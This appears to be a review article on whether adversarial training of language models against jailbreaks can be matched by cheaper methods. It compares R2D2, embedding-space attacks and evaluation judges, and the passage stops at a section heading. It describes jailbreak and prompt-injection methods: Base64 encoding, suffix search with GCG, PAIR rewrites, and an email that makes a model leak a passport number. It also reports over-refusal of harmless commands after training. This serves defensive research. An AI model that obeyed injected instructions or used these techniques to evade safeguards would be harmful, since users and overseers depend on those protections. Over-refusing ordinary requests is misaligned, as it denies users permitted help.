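# Can adversarial training's robustness be matched without running attacks during training? Consistency and self-evaluation alternatives

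## Adversarial training and what would count as matching it

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist inputs designed to make it fail. During training, an algorithm searches for inputs that break the current network, the developer trains the network to handle them correctly, and the search starts again on the updated network. The method comes from image recognition, but researchers now also use it to defend large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly.

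The search for attacks can take up nearly all of the computation in adversarial training, so researchers have looked for methods that omit it. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. Self-evaluation uses the model's own judgement of a request or an answer to decide whether to give the answer. Whether either can match adversarial training depends on what "without attacks" means and on how one measures robustness.

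### Why refusal training fails on disguised requests

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of it. One of its milder examples is a question about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 refused the plain question but answered it when also instructed to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. Claude v1.3 refused the question in English but answered it when it was written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

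Wei and colleagues give two explanations. The first is competing objectives. The model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In ordinary text, a refusal seldom follows an enthusiastic opening, so the plausible continuation is the harmful answer. When they replaced the enthusiastic opening with "Hello!", the attack stopped working. The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so it can learn to read Base64 without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it.

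Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the test prompts. The models date from 2023, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests it by combining disguises that a model resists when each is used alone.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) calls a plain request the clean prompt, and the same request with misleading text around it the wrapped prompt. A model that refuses the clean prompt already behaves correctly, so training has to make it refuse the wrapped prompt too.

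### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training for image classifiers as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the output the developer wants, and δ is the change an attacker makes to the input. The network f has weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L grows as the network's output moves away from y. The inner step, "max over δ", is the attack, which picks the most damaging change from the set of changes the attacker may make. E averages the resulting worst-case loss over the training examples. The outer step, "min over θ", is the training, which adjusts the weights to make this average as small as possible.

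In practice, an attack algorithm runs for a limited number of steps, and training uses the most damaging δ the algorithm finds. Each update to θ can change which δ does the most damage, so the search has to run again, and this repeated inner search is the attack loop.

Mądry and colleagues point out that a small worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed change will fool the network. This guarantee covers only the allowed changes, which in their work on images were small shifts in pixel values. For language, a set containing every possible rewording of a request is hard even to define.

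Language models need a slightly different loss. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe an attacker who aims at one particular harmful answer, ŷ, while the developer wants a refusal, y. Training then reduces

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ)

where f(y | x + δ) is the probability of the refusal given the attacked prompt. The left-hand term makes the refusal more likely and the right-hand term makes the harmful answer less likely. A model could satisfy both by refusing everything, so developers usually add a term that rewards normal answers to harmless prompts.

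Two further difficulties are specific to language. The first arises because a model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it has never learned to recover once an attack has made it begin a harmful answer. The second is that the average E covers only the requests in the training set. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this is why models remain vulnerable to simple changes, such as putting a request in the past tense or in another language.

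### Two common attacks

Attacks differ in the access they need. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who has the model's weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which may include the probability of each possible token or only the finished text.

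Two attacks appear in tests of almost every defence. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack that uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to the request. The string usually looks like gibberish, and it sometimes works on other models too. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) is a black-box attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in readable prose and revises it after seeing the target's reply. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) capped PAIR at 90 queries per request, compared with about 256,000 for GCG.

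### Degrees of "without attacks"

Training methods lie on a scale according to how much they use attacks.

| Use of attacks in training | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Text attacks in the loop | An algorithm searches for new jailbreak text against the current model, before each update or every few updates. |
| Attacks on internal values in the loop | The search still runs during training, but it alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and produces no text. |
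| Offline attack data only | The developer collects or generates jailbreak prompts once, before training, and does not renew them as the model changes. |
| Hand-written wrappers only | People write a few templates, such as a role-play frame, and insert plain requests into them. No algorithm searches for anything. |
| No attack data at all | The model trains on plain requests and ordinary text. |

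Most methods that their developers call attack-free belong in the middle of this table, because they still use offline attack data. Irpan and colleagues, for example, write that consistency training needs "no adversarial optimization", which is accurate in that no search runs during training. But to build their training set, they took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, and generated several jailbreaks for each one with role-play, adversarial prefixes and suffixes, and long lists of innocent requests. They then kept only the cases in which the model, before training, refused the clean prompt and answered the jailbreak version, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

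Xhonneux and colleagues treat training on collected attacks as a separate kind of method, because it does not adapt the model to worst-case attacks as they change. Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences, argue that only optimising attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used there. Much of their evidence comes from image classifiers, so it is a strong reason for caution about language models but is not conclusive.

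### Four tests for matching

A method that runs no attacks during training matches adversarial training if it does as well on four measures: attack success under an adaptive attacker, attack success on unseen types of attack, loss of usefulness, and total cost. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that get a harmful answer from the model.

A static attack is a fixed set of prompts made without reference to the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises against it, and can succeed far more often against the same model. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse anything that looks like role-play, then tests it on 100 old jailbreaks, one for each of 100 harmful requests. Ninety-seven use role-play and fail. Two of the other three succeed, so the static ASR is 2%. An attacker who knows about the training avoids role-play,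 tries a different disguise, and revises it after each refusal. If this works for 90 of the 100 requests, the adaptive ASR is 90%. The static ASR is low mostly because nearly all the old jailbreaks used role-play.

Real models show gaps of this size. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that fixed attack templates succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B with no added defence, while an attacker trained against that model by reinforcement learning succeeded 94% of the time. Even an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, since a better attacker could succeed more often.

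A replacement method could match adversarial training on unseen types of attack and still offer little protection. Hu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that was adversarially trained on internal values. GCG succeeded on 4% of requests, down from 39% for the original model, and PAIR on 13%, down from 30%. But an "inpainting" attack, in which a different kind of language model starts from a harmful answer and fills in a prompt likely to lead to it, succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with 98% for the original model.

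A model can be robust simply by refusing everything, so a fair comparison also has to measure over-refusal and lost capability. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and MMLU measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, adversarial training cut the model's XSTest score from 0.660 to 0.464 but barely changed its MMLU score, which went from 0.638 to 0.637, so MMLU alone would not have revealed the increase in over-refusal.

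A method's total computation includes what it uses at answer time as well as in training. If a method saves S units of computation in training but adds c units to every answer, the saving is gone after S/c answers. For example, a hypothetical method that saves 1,000 GPU-hours in training but adds a tenth of a GPU-second to each answer would lose its saving after 36 million answers, or 36 days for a service giving a million answers a day.

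### How judges score answers

Testing produces too many answers for people to read, so researchers use automated judges. The simplest judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. This overstates how often attacks succeed, because an answer can contain no refusal and still be useless to the attacker.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge that also asks whether the answer would help the attacker. A language model reads the original request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is on scales of 1 to 5, which the method converts to a range of 0 to 1. The score is

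(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal (refused = 1) always scores zero. An answer that does not refuse but rates 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375. Many studies count an attack as successful above 0.5, so this attack would fail. On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, phrase matching overestimated harmfulness by an average of 0.484 on the 0-to-1 scale, and StrongREJECT by 0.012. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse, which is one reason for the difference.

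The choice of judge can reverse an attack's ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first under phrase matching, with an attack success rate of 96.0%, and last under a judge using the StrongREJECT criteria, with 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 answers they examined from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

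Judges also miss jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose a judge that raised few false alarms, but it missed 47% of the jailbreaks that a majority of three human experts had identified in a sample of 100 answers. Nasr and colleagues add that an attack can fool the judge, since it is also a model, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Why one answer per prompt understates risk

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on the next. Many tests nevertheless take a single answer, often with the randomness switched off, a setting that *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes as the dominant one. An attacker can just ask again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

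1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues saw the effect without any jailbreak when they sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, the StrongREJECT-style judge found no successes. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests (about 42% in an informal reading by hand).

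Repetition can also change which attack looks more dangerous. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR@1 as the rate of success on a single attempt and ASR@N as the rate of at least one success in N attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes a request's text had a lower ASR@1 than a more elaborate attack but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) scores ten answers per prompt and reports both the average, which measures how reliably a jailbreak works, and the highest score, which measures the worst it can produce.

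It is less clear how many answers are enough. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) concludes that about three per prompt reveal most of the observable vulnerability, which seems to conflict with results where attack success rates keep rising over dozens of attempts. The formula suggests how both can be true. Three answers have an 87.5% chance of exposing a jailbreak that works half the time, but only about a 3% chance of exposing one that works 1% of the time. A small sample is therefore enough to find a model's common failures, but a successful defence leaves mostly rare ones, which take many more answers to find.

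## What running attacks during training costs and buys

Searching for attacks was slow, so early attempts to train language models on them did the search mostly outside training. Jain and colleagues (2023) trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with poor results, and Ge and colleagues (2023) generated new attacks only four times during training. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) then introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which runs the suffix attack GCG before every update. R2D2 is now mainly of historical interest as a defence, but researchers still use it as the standard example of adversarial training on text.

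### How R2D2 works

At each step, GCG uses gradients to propose several hundred single-token changes to a suffix, runs the model on each and keeps the best. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a processor widely used for AI, to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. If every training update required eight attacks made from scratch, 500 updates would take one A100 about 56 days.

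R2D2 saves time by reusing old attacks. It keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each consisting of a harmful request with a suffix and the opening of the harmful answer that the attack aims for. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw eight test cases from the pool at random.
2. Run GCG on each for five steps against the current model, starting from the suffix that the last search left behind.
3. Update the model's weights using the improved attacks.

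Each case comes up about 22 times over 500 training steps, so the suffixes keep adapting as the model changes. R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied.

The weight update reduces the sum of three losses. Writing x for the attacked prompt, t for the harmful opening and r for a fixed refusal sentence, the two that concern safety are

away loss = −log(1 − f(t | x))

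toward loss = −log f(r | x)

They serve the same purposes as the two terms of the language-model loss given earlier. The third loss is the ordinary training loss on a set of harmless conversations.

The away loss shrinks quickly as the model improves, from 0.69 when the harmful opening has a probability of 50% to 0.01 when the probability is 1%, so training then does little to lower the probability further. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this form in their own method and found that it balanced robustness and usefulness considerably less well than the log f(ŷ | x + δ) term described earlier, which has no lower limit.

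### Counting the cost

Xhonneux and colleagues estimated R2D2's cost by counting passes through the network. A forward pass runs the model on one input, and a backward pass computes gradients. Suppose each batch has u harmless and h harmful examples, GCG tries C candidates in each of k steps, and training lasts T iterations. Then

forward passes = [u + 2h + h(C + 1)k] × T

backward passes = [u + 2h + hk] × T

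The terms u + 2h are the cost of computing the losses: one pass for each harmless example and two for each harmful one, because the toward and away losses need a pass each. The remaining term in each line is the cost of the attacks. With 224 harmless and 32 harmful examples per batch, 512 candidates, five attack steps and 2,000 iterations, the result is

forward: (224 + 64 + 82,080) × 2,000 = 164,736,000

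backward: (224 + 64 + 160) × 2,000 = 896,000

Training takes 165,632,000 passes in total, and the attacks account for 164,480,000 of them, or 99.3%. Without the attacks, the same training would need 1,152,000 passes, about 144 times fewer. Nearly all the passes come from testing candidates. For every harmful example in a batch, GCG makes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes before the model trains on that example.

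These settings partly follow the code that Mazeika and colleagues released. Their paper describes a smaller run of 500 iterations with eight attacked cases each. If the batch still contains 224 harmless examples, the formula gives about 10.5 million passes. The total is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 16, but the attacks still account for roughly 98% of it.

Measured times also show that running attacks makes training slow. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one R2D2 update of Mistral 7B, a small open model, at 1,567.8 seconds (about 26 minutes) on one A100. At that speed, 2,000 updates would take 871 hours. Mazeika and colleagues report that their 500 iterations took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

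### What R2D2 gained

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the Mistral 7B base model. The closest comparison is Zephyr 7B, which other developers made from the same base model without training it to avoid harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench's text requests.

| Attack | How it works | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search for a suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% |
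| AutoDAN | Evolves hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Human jailbreaks | Fixed templates collected from the internet | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request repeatedly | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Like PAIR, but explores several rewrites in a branching tree | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 nearly stopped the attack used in its training from succeeding, and helped considerably against AutoDAN and the human templates. It did little against attacks in which another model rewrites the request in readable prose. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that robustness to many kinds of attack may require training on many kinds.

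Some of the improvement probably did not come from running attacks during training. Given HarmBench's self-contained requests without any disguise, Zephyr gave a harmful answer 83% of the time and the R2D2 model 1% of the time. Ordinary refusal training would also have closed much of that gap, but the experiment did not include a model trained on the same requests without attacks.

Llama 2 7B Chat is a useful second comparison because its developer trained it to refuse, using several rounds of human-written attacks. GCG succeeded against it 32.5% of the time, far more often than against R2D2. But PAIR succeeded against it only 9.3% of the time, compared with 48.0% against R2D2. The comparison is rough because the two models have different origins, but it suggests that R2D2's training loop mostly protected it against suffixes.

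Xhonneux and colleagues later retested the R2D2 model on 40 harmful requests. GCG never succeeded. PAIR succeeded 40% of the time according to their text and 60% according to their results table, so the model is very vulnerable to PAIR either way.

### What R2D2 lost

The same retest revealed severe over-refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like HarmBench's harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story". Zephyr answered all 40, but the R2D2 model answered only 17. It would tell a story if the request began with "Could you please". The harmful requests used in training were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse that phrasing as well as harmful content.

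This shortcut also left the model vulnerable to harmful requests phrased politely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that 12.5% of these requests succeeded without any search for an attack.

Standard tests had not revealed the problem. The R2D2 model scored 61.7 on the knowledge test MMLU, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3. But researchers usually run MMLU without the formatting that marks a text as a user's message, and the R2D2 model refused much less often without it. With the formatting, it refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while Zephyr refused none. MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, does use the formatting, yet the R2D2 model scored 6.0, not far below the 6.5 of a comparable Mistral model. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that the model looked useful on MT-Bench because its requests have a different style.

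### How robustness grows with more attacks

R2D2 is a single training run, so it cannot show how much each additional round of attacks helps. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using classifiers. They built these from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that picks a category, such as spam or not spam. In each round of adversarial training, they ran attacks on 200 examples against the current model, added the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unattacked data.

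On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size trained this way. This took little computation compared with the models' original training. For Pythia models detecting spam, adversarial training with 0.001% of the original training computation cut the success rate of GCG attacks at one strength from 50% to under 10%.

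An attacker can respond by searching for longer. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the developer spends more on adversarial training. If A is the attacker's computation and D the developer's, the relationship is roughly

A ∝ D^s

and s was below 1 for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the developer's spending would force the attacker to spend only 1.41 times as much. When both sides double their spending, attacks therefore succeed more often. This does not mean that attacking is cheaper overall, since the developer pays for training once and the attacker may have to pay for a new search for each input.

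Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness, though each round took more compute. They also became harder to attack for a given amount of compute used on defense. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but this extrapolates beyond the model sizes they tested. Without safety training, their larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the computation needed to break models on HarmBench requests, similarly finds that a larger attack budget predictably raises the success rate, while a larger model is not consistently more robust.

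Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks that differed from the one used in training. Training on GCG protected models against BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds a suffix. When GCG placed its string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When GCG placed the string at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it. Training against an attack algorithm therefore may not protect a model when the same algorithm places its string elsewhere.

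Attacks that take little compute were a poor substitute for GCG in training. Howe and colleagues trained some models on suffixes of random tokens, which require no gradients, and then attacked them with GCG. GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and larger models benefited less.

### A comparison of costs in classifiers

An attack search that uses more computation does not always produce a more robust model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared R2D2 with latent adversarial training on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Latent adversarial training keeps an attack loop but alters the model's internal values instead of the text. The table shows the computation per training step and how often GCG succeeded after training.

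| Model | R2D2: trillion operations per step | Latent: trillion operations per step | R2D2: GCG success | Latent: GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,750 | 167 | 58% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 331 | 66 | 35% | 10% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 162 | 29 | 19% | 14% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, R2D2 used about 22 times as much computation per step and left the model far more vulnerable. Its disadvantage was smaller on the other two models. He and colleagues used Howe and colleagues' version of R2D2, which has a growing pool of attacked examples, and they note that more rounds might improve its robustness but would take more computation. The table therefore shows R2D2's results for only one training budget, and it may be able to do much better.

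These results may not carry over to a chatbot's open-ended answers. A film review has a correct label, so an attack succeeds if the classifier's label changes, but deciding whether a long answer is harmful requires a judge, which can be wrong. A classifier also makes one decision, while a chatbot chooses its answer token by token and can begin with a refusal but comply later.

Jailbreaks can also take a wider range of forms than attacks on a review classifier. An attack on a review classifier has to preserve the review's meaning, because rewriting a positive review as a negative one would change the correct label. Both sets of experiments used only short strings of added tokens. A jailbreak can rewrite the entire request and put it in a new setting, as PAIR does. Mazeika and colleagues similarly distinguish small changes that preserve meaning from a search over all possible inputs.

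Finally, the R2D2 version of Llama-3.1-8B was 100% accurate on unattacked reviews in the film-review test, but a classifier cannot refuse to answer, so this result cannot show whether similar training would make a chatbot reject harmless requests. He et al. leave open-ended generation to future work.

### New attacks or a fixed set

The case for running attacks during training depends on whether attacks against the current model teach it more than attacks collected beforehand. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a guard model, a separate model that classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe before a chatbot sees it. The attacker keeps a pool of strategies for disguising prompts. It finds new strategies in public sources, mutates and combines old ones, and keeps those that work against a test model. For each training prompt, it tries disguises until one fools the current guard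 or it runs out of attempts. The guard then trains on both the plain and the disguised prompt.

Qi and colleagues compared this method with variants that used the same budget and number of training samples. They measured the average share of harmful prompts that each guard caught across nine public test sets:

| Training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks, made in advance by the final attacker | 89.6% |
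| New attacks during training, from the final attacker's unchanging pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| New attacks during training, from a pool that also evolves | 95.0% |

Qwen3Guard, the guard model that Qi and colleagues built on, caught 84.7%. Training on the fixed set therefore gave nearly half of the total improvement. Generating attacks during training and letting the strategies evolve gave the rest, cutting the share of missed prompts from 10.4% to 5.0%. But the nine test sets consist of existing prompts, so these figures do not measure resistance to an adaptive attacker.

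Qi and colleagues also tested families of attack that they had excluded from training. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54% to 26% as the attacker's pool grew from 50 to 200 strategies. It fell only to 49% when the pool stayed at 50, and to 38% when the pool grew without feedback from the current guard. This is good evidence that variety and feedback help against new attacks, but weaker evidence for running the loop at all, because the test left out the guard trained on a fixed set of attacks from the 200-strategy attacker.

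The attacker also disguised harmless prompts, and training on them reduced over-refusal. The finished guard accepted 80.0% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It accepted 59.0% when trained without the disguised harmless prompts and 25.0% when trained without any harmless prompts. An attack loop can supply examples of prompts a model should accept, though R2D2's loop did not.

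Results for a guard may not apply to a chatbot, since a guard only classifies prompts. Qi and colleagues also tested chatbots from two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, which had trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The DARWIN attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against all the released defenders. Their training had not protected them against an attacker with a wider choice of strategies.

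### Attack training in Gemini

Google DeepMind used attack training on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5, to make it resist instructions hidden in material it reads for a user (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). For example, an attacker might send an email containing text that makes the model forward the user's passport number. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user's request is harmless and the attacker is someone else. The training problem is similar, though, because the model has to behave as it would have without the added text.

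The team created a large and varied set of conversations in which the model uses tools such as email. They then used TAP and two other attacks to find hidden instructions that worked, and generated many thousands more from these. To obtain good answers for training, they added a warning to the prompt and kept only responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. They fine-tuned the model on this offline dataset, which was complete before fine-tuning began, and also applied adversarial training through reinforcement learning.

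The team then ran new attacks against Gemini 2.5, using the same three algorithms that had helped produce the training data. Success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points compared with Gemini 2.0, but the drop varied widely by attack. Beam Search, which builds suffixes from random-looking tokens, fell from 74.8% to 4.2% in an email test and from 98.6% to zero in a calendar test. TAP, which writes readable text, fell from 99.8% to 53.6% with email but only from 100% to 94.6% with the calendar. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. As with R2D2, training worked much better against gibberish than against readable attacks.

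The team had a static set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team writes that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

The two versions of Gemini also differ in ways unrelated to this training, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. The team believes Gemini 2.5's greater general ability partly offset the gains, because a model that follows instructions better can also be easier to attack. Their finding that the training did not harm usefulness has the same problem. They cite the model's score on a public leaderboard, where it matched other leading models, but they do not report results for a version of Gemini 2.5 without the attack training.

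The largest improvement against TAP on the calendar test came from adding an instruction not to reveal private information, which required no further training. The instruction cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same instruction, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which had not been trained against attacks, so most of the protection in this test came from the instruction. The instruction also makes the model less useful, because users sometimes want it to share their private information with someone they trust.

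## Cheaper attacks on the model's internal values

Nearly all of R2D2's computation goes into testing candidate tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues kept the attack loop but made it need far less computation by attacking the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Methods that run no attacks during training therefore have to compete with a form of adversarial training that uses much less computation than R2D2.

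### Why attacks on embeddings are fast

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and computes everything else from these lists. An attacker who can only send text has to choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Gradients describe the effects of only tiny changes to an embedding, and swapping one token for another is a large change, so GCG can use gradients only to propose swaps and then has to run the model on each one.

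An attack on embeddings avoids this guessing. It adds a small vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token i in the prompt, and adjusts all these vectors at once to make the harmful answer more likely. The attack may use any changes that satisfy

‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the length of the vector. Xhonneux and colleagues set the limit ε relative to the average length of the model's embeddings, at 0.05 for Mistral 7B, for example. Each step of the attack is

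δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δ))

f(ŷ | x + δ) is again the probability of the harmful answer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to δ. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every number in δ moves up or down by the step size α. The algorithm shortens any vector that becomes longer than ε. Each step needs only one forward and one backward pass.

The altered embeddings usually match no real tokens, so nobody could type such an attack. Swapping a token for an unrelated one also tends to change the embedding by much more than ε allows. So it isn't obvious that training on these attacks should protect a model against text attacks.

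### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues built two training methods on this attack. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) reduces the following loss, shown here without its weights:

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(yᵤ | xᵤ)

The first two terms are the safety loss given earlier, with y as the refusal. The last term is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, with prompts xᵤ and answers yᵤ. In early runs, the term for the harmful answer tended to dominate, and models stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore gives each safety term a cut-off, beyond which further improvement barely reduces the total loss.

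Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) needs no harmless conversations. It compares the model in training, f, with a frozen copy of the original model, f₀:

h = log [f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x)] − log [f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x)]

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

h measures how much more strongly the model under attack favours the refusal over the harmful answer than the original model did on the plain prompt. If β is 0.25, the loss is smallest when h is 2, where the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer are e², or about 7.4, times the original model's odds. The loss rises when h goes above 2, so training doesn't keep pushing the model further from its original behaviour, which helps to prevent it from refusing everything.

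### How much computation this saves

An embedding attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, while an attack in R2D2 takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward. One weight update of Mistral 7B takes 3.2 seconds with embedding attacks and 26 minutes with R2D2, although the embedding-attack batch is a quarter of the size. The full training run takes 552,960 passes for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT, which is 299 and about 708 times fewer than the 165.6 million estimated for R2D2. R2D2's published settings suggest that it needs only 10.5 million passes, which would lower the ratios to about 19 and 45.

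The difference in money is even smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training Zephyr 7B costs $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2.

Attacks still account for much of the computation. A CAPO batch contains 64 harmful examples. Computing the loss takes 128 forward passes and the attacks take 640, each with as many backward passes, so the attacks make up 83% of the total. Removing them would cut CAPO's computation to a sixth. It would only roughly halve the computation for CAT, which uses a larger share of its passes on harmless conversations.

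Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO with one attack step instead of ten. By the same count, the attacks add only 50% to the computation needed for training without them. On Gemma 2B, one-step training cut GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version. It also lowered scores on general tests slightly more. They did not test the one-step model against other attacks. If it resists those as well as the ten-step model does, a method without attacks could save very little computation in training.

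### Results on five models

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The table gives attack success rates before and after CAT.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
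| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

CAT greatly reduced GCG's success rate on every model, even though training used no text attacks. Its effect on PAIR varied much more between models. PAIR's success rate fell sharply on Zephyr but not at all on Phi-3-Mini, and it still succeeded on most requests against Mistral.

CAPO did better against PAIR on the two models where Xhonneux and colleagues tried it. PAIR succeeded 12.5% of the time on Gemma and never on Phi-3-Mini, where GCG and AutoDAN also failed every time. But prompts that began with 64 examples of compliant answers succeeded against the Phi-3-Mini model 17.5% of the time.

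Both methods made the models less useful. Zephyr's MT-Bench score fell from 7.28 to 5.51 after CAT, and Mistral's from 6.74 to 5.81. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of a set of harmless commands before training, 90% after CAPO and 65% after CAT.

### The same training without attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues also tested whether CAPO's gains came from the attacks or simply from fine-tuning the model to refuse, by training with the CAPO loss but no attacks. On Gemma 2B, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points, or one request out of 40, compared with 52.5 points with attacks. On Phi-3-Mini, it rose by 2.5 points, whereas full CAPO had lowered it from 25% to zero. A different loss, also used without attacks, left the rate unchanged on one model and lowered it by 2.5 points on the other.

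This is direct evidence that the attacks mattered. Refusal fine-tuning on plain requests was not enough to protect either model from GCG.

However, the experiment does not show that the attacks had to be generated during training, because the models trained without attacks were never trained on altered prompts. They might have become more robust if they had been trained on jailbreaks collected in advance, or trained to respond to a wrapped prompt as they did to the clean one. Xhonneux and colleagues tested neither option. They also used only GCG for this comparison, so it is unknown how the models would have fared against readable attacks such as PAIR.

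### Attacks on hidden layers

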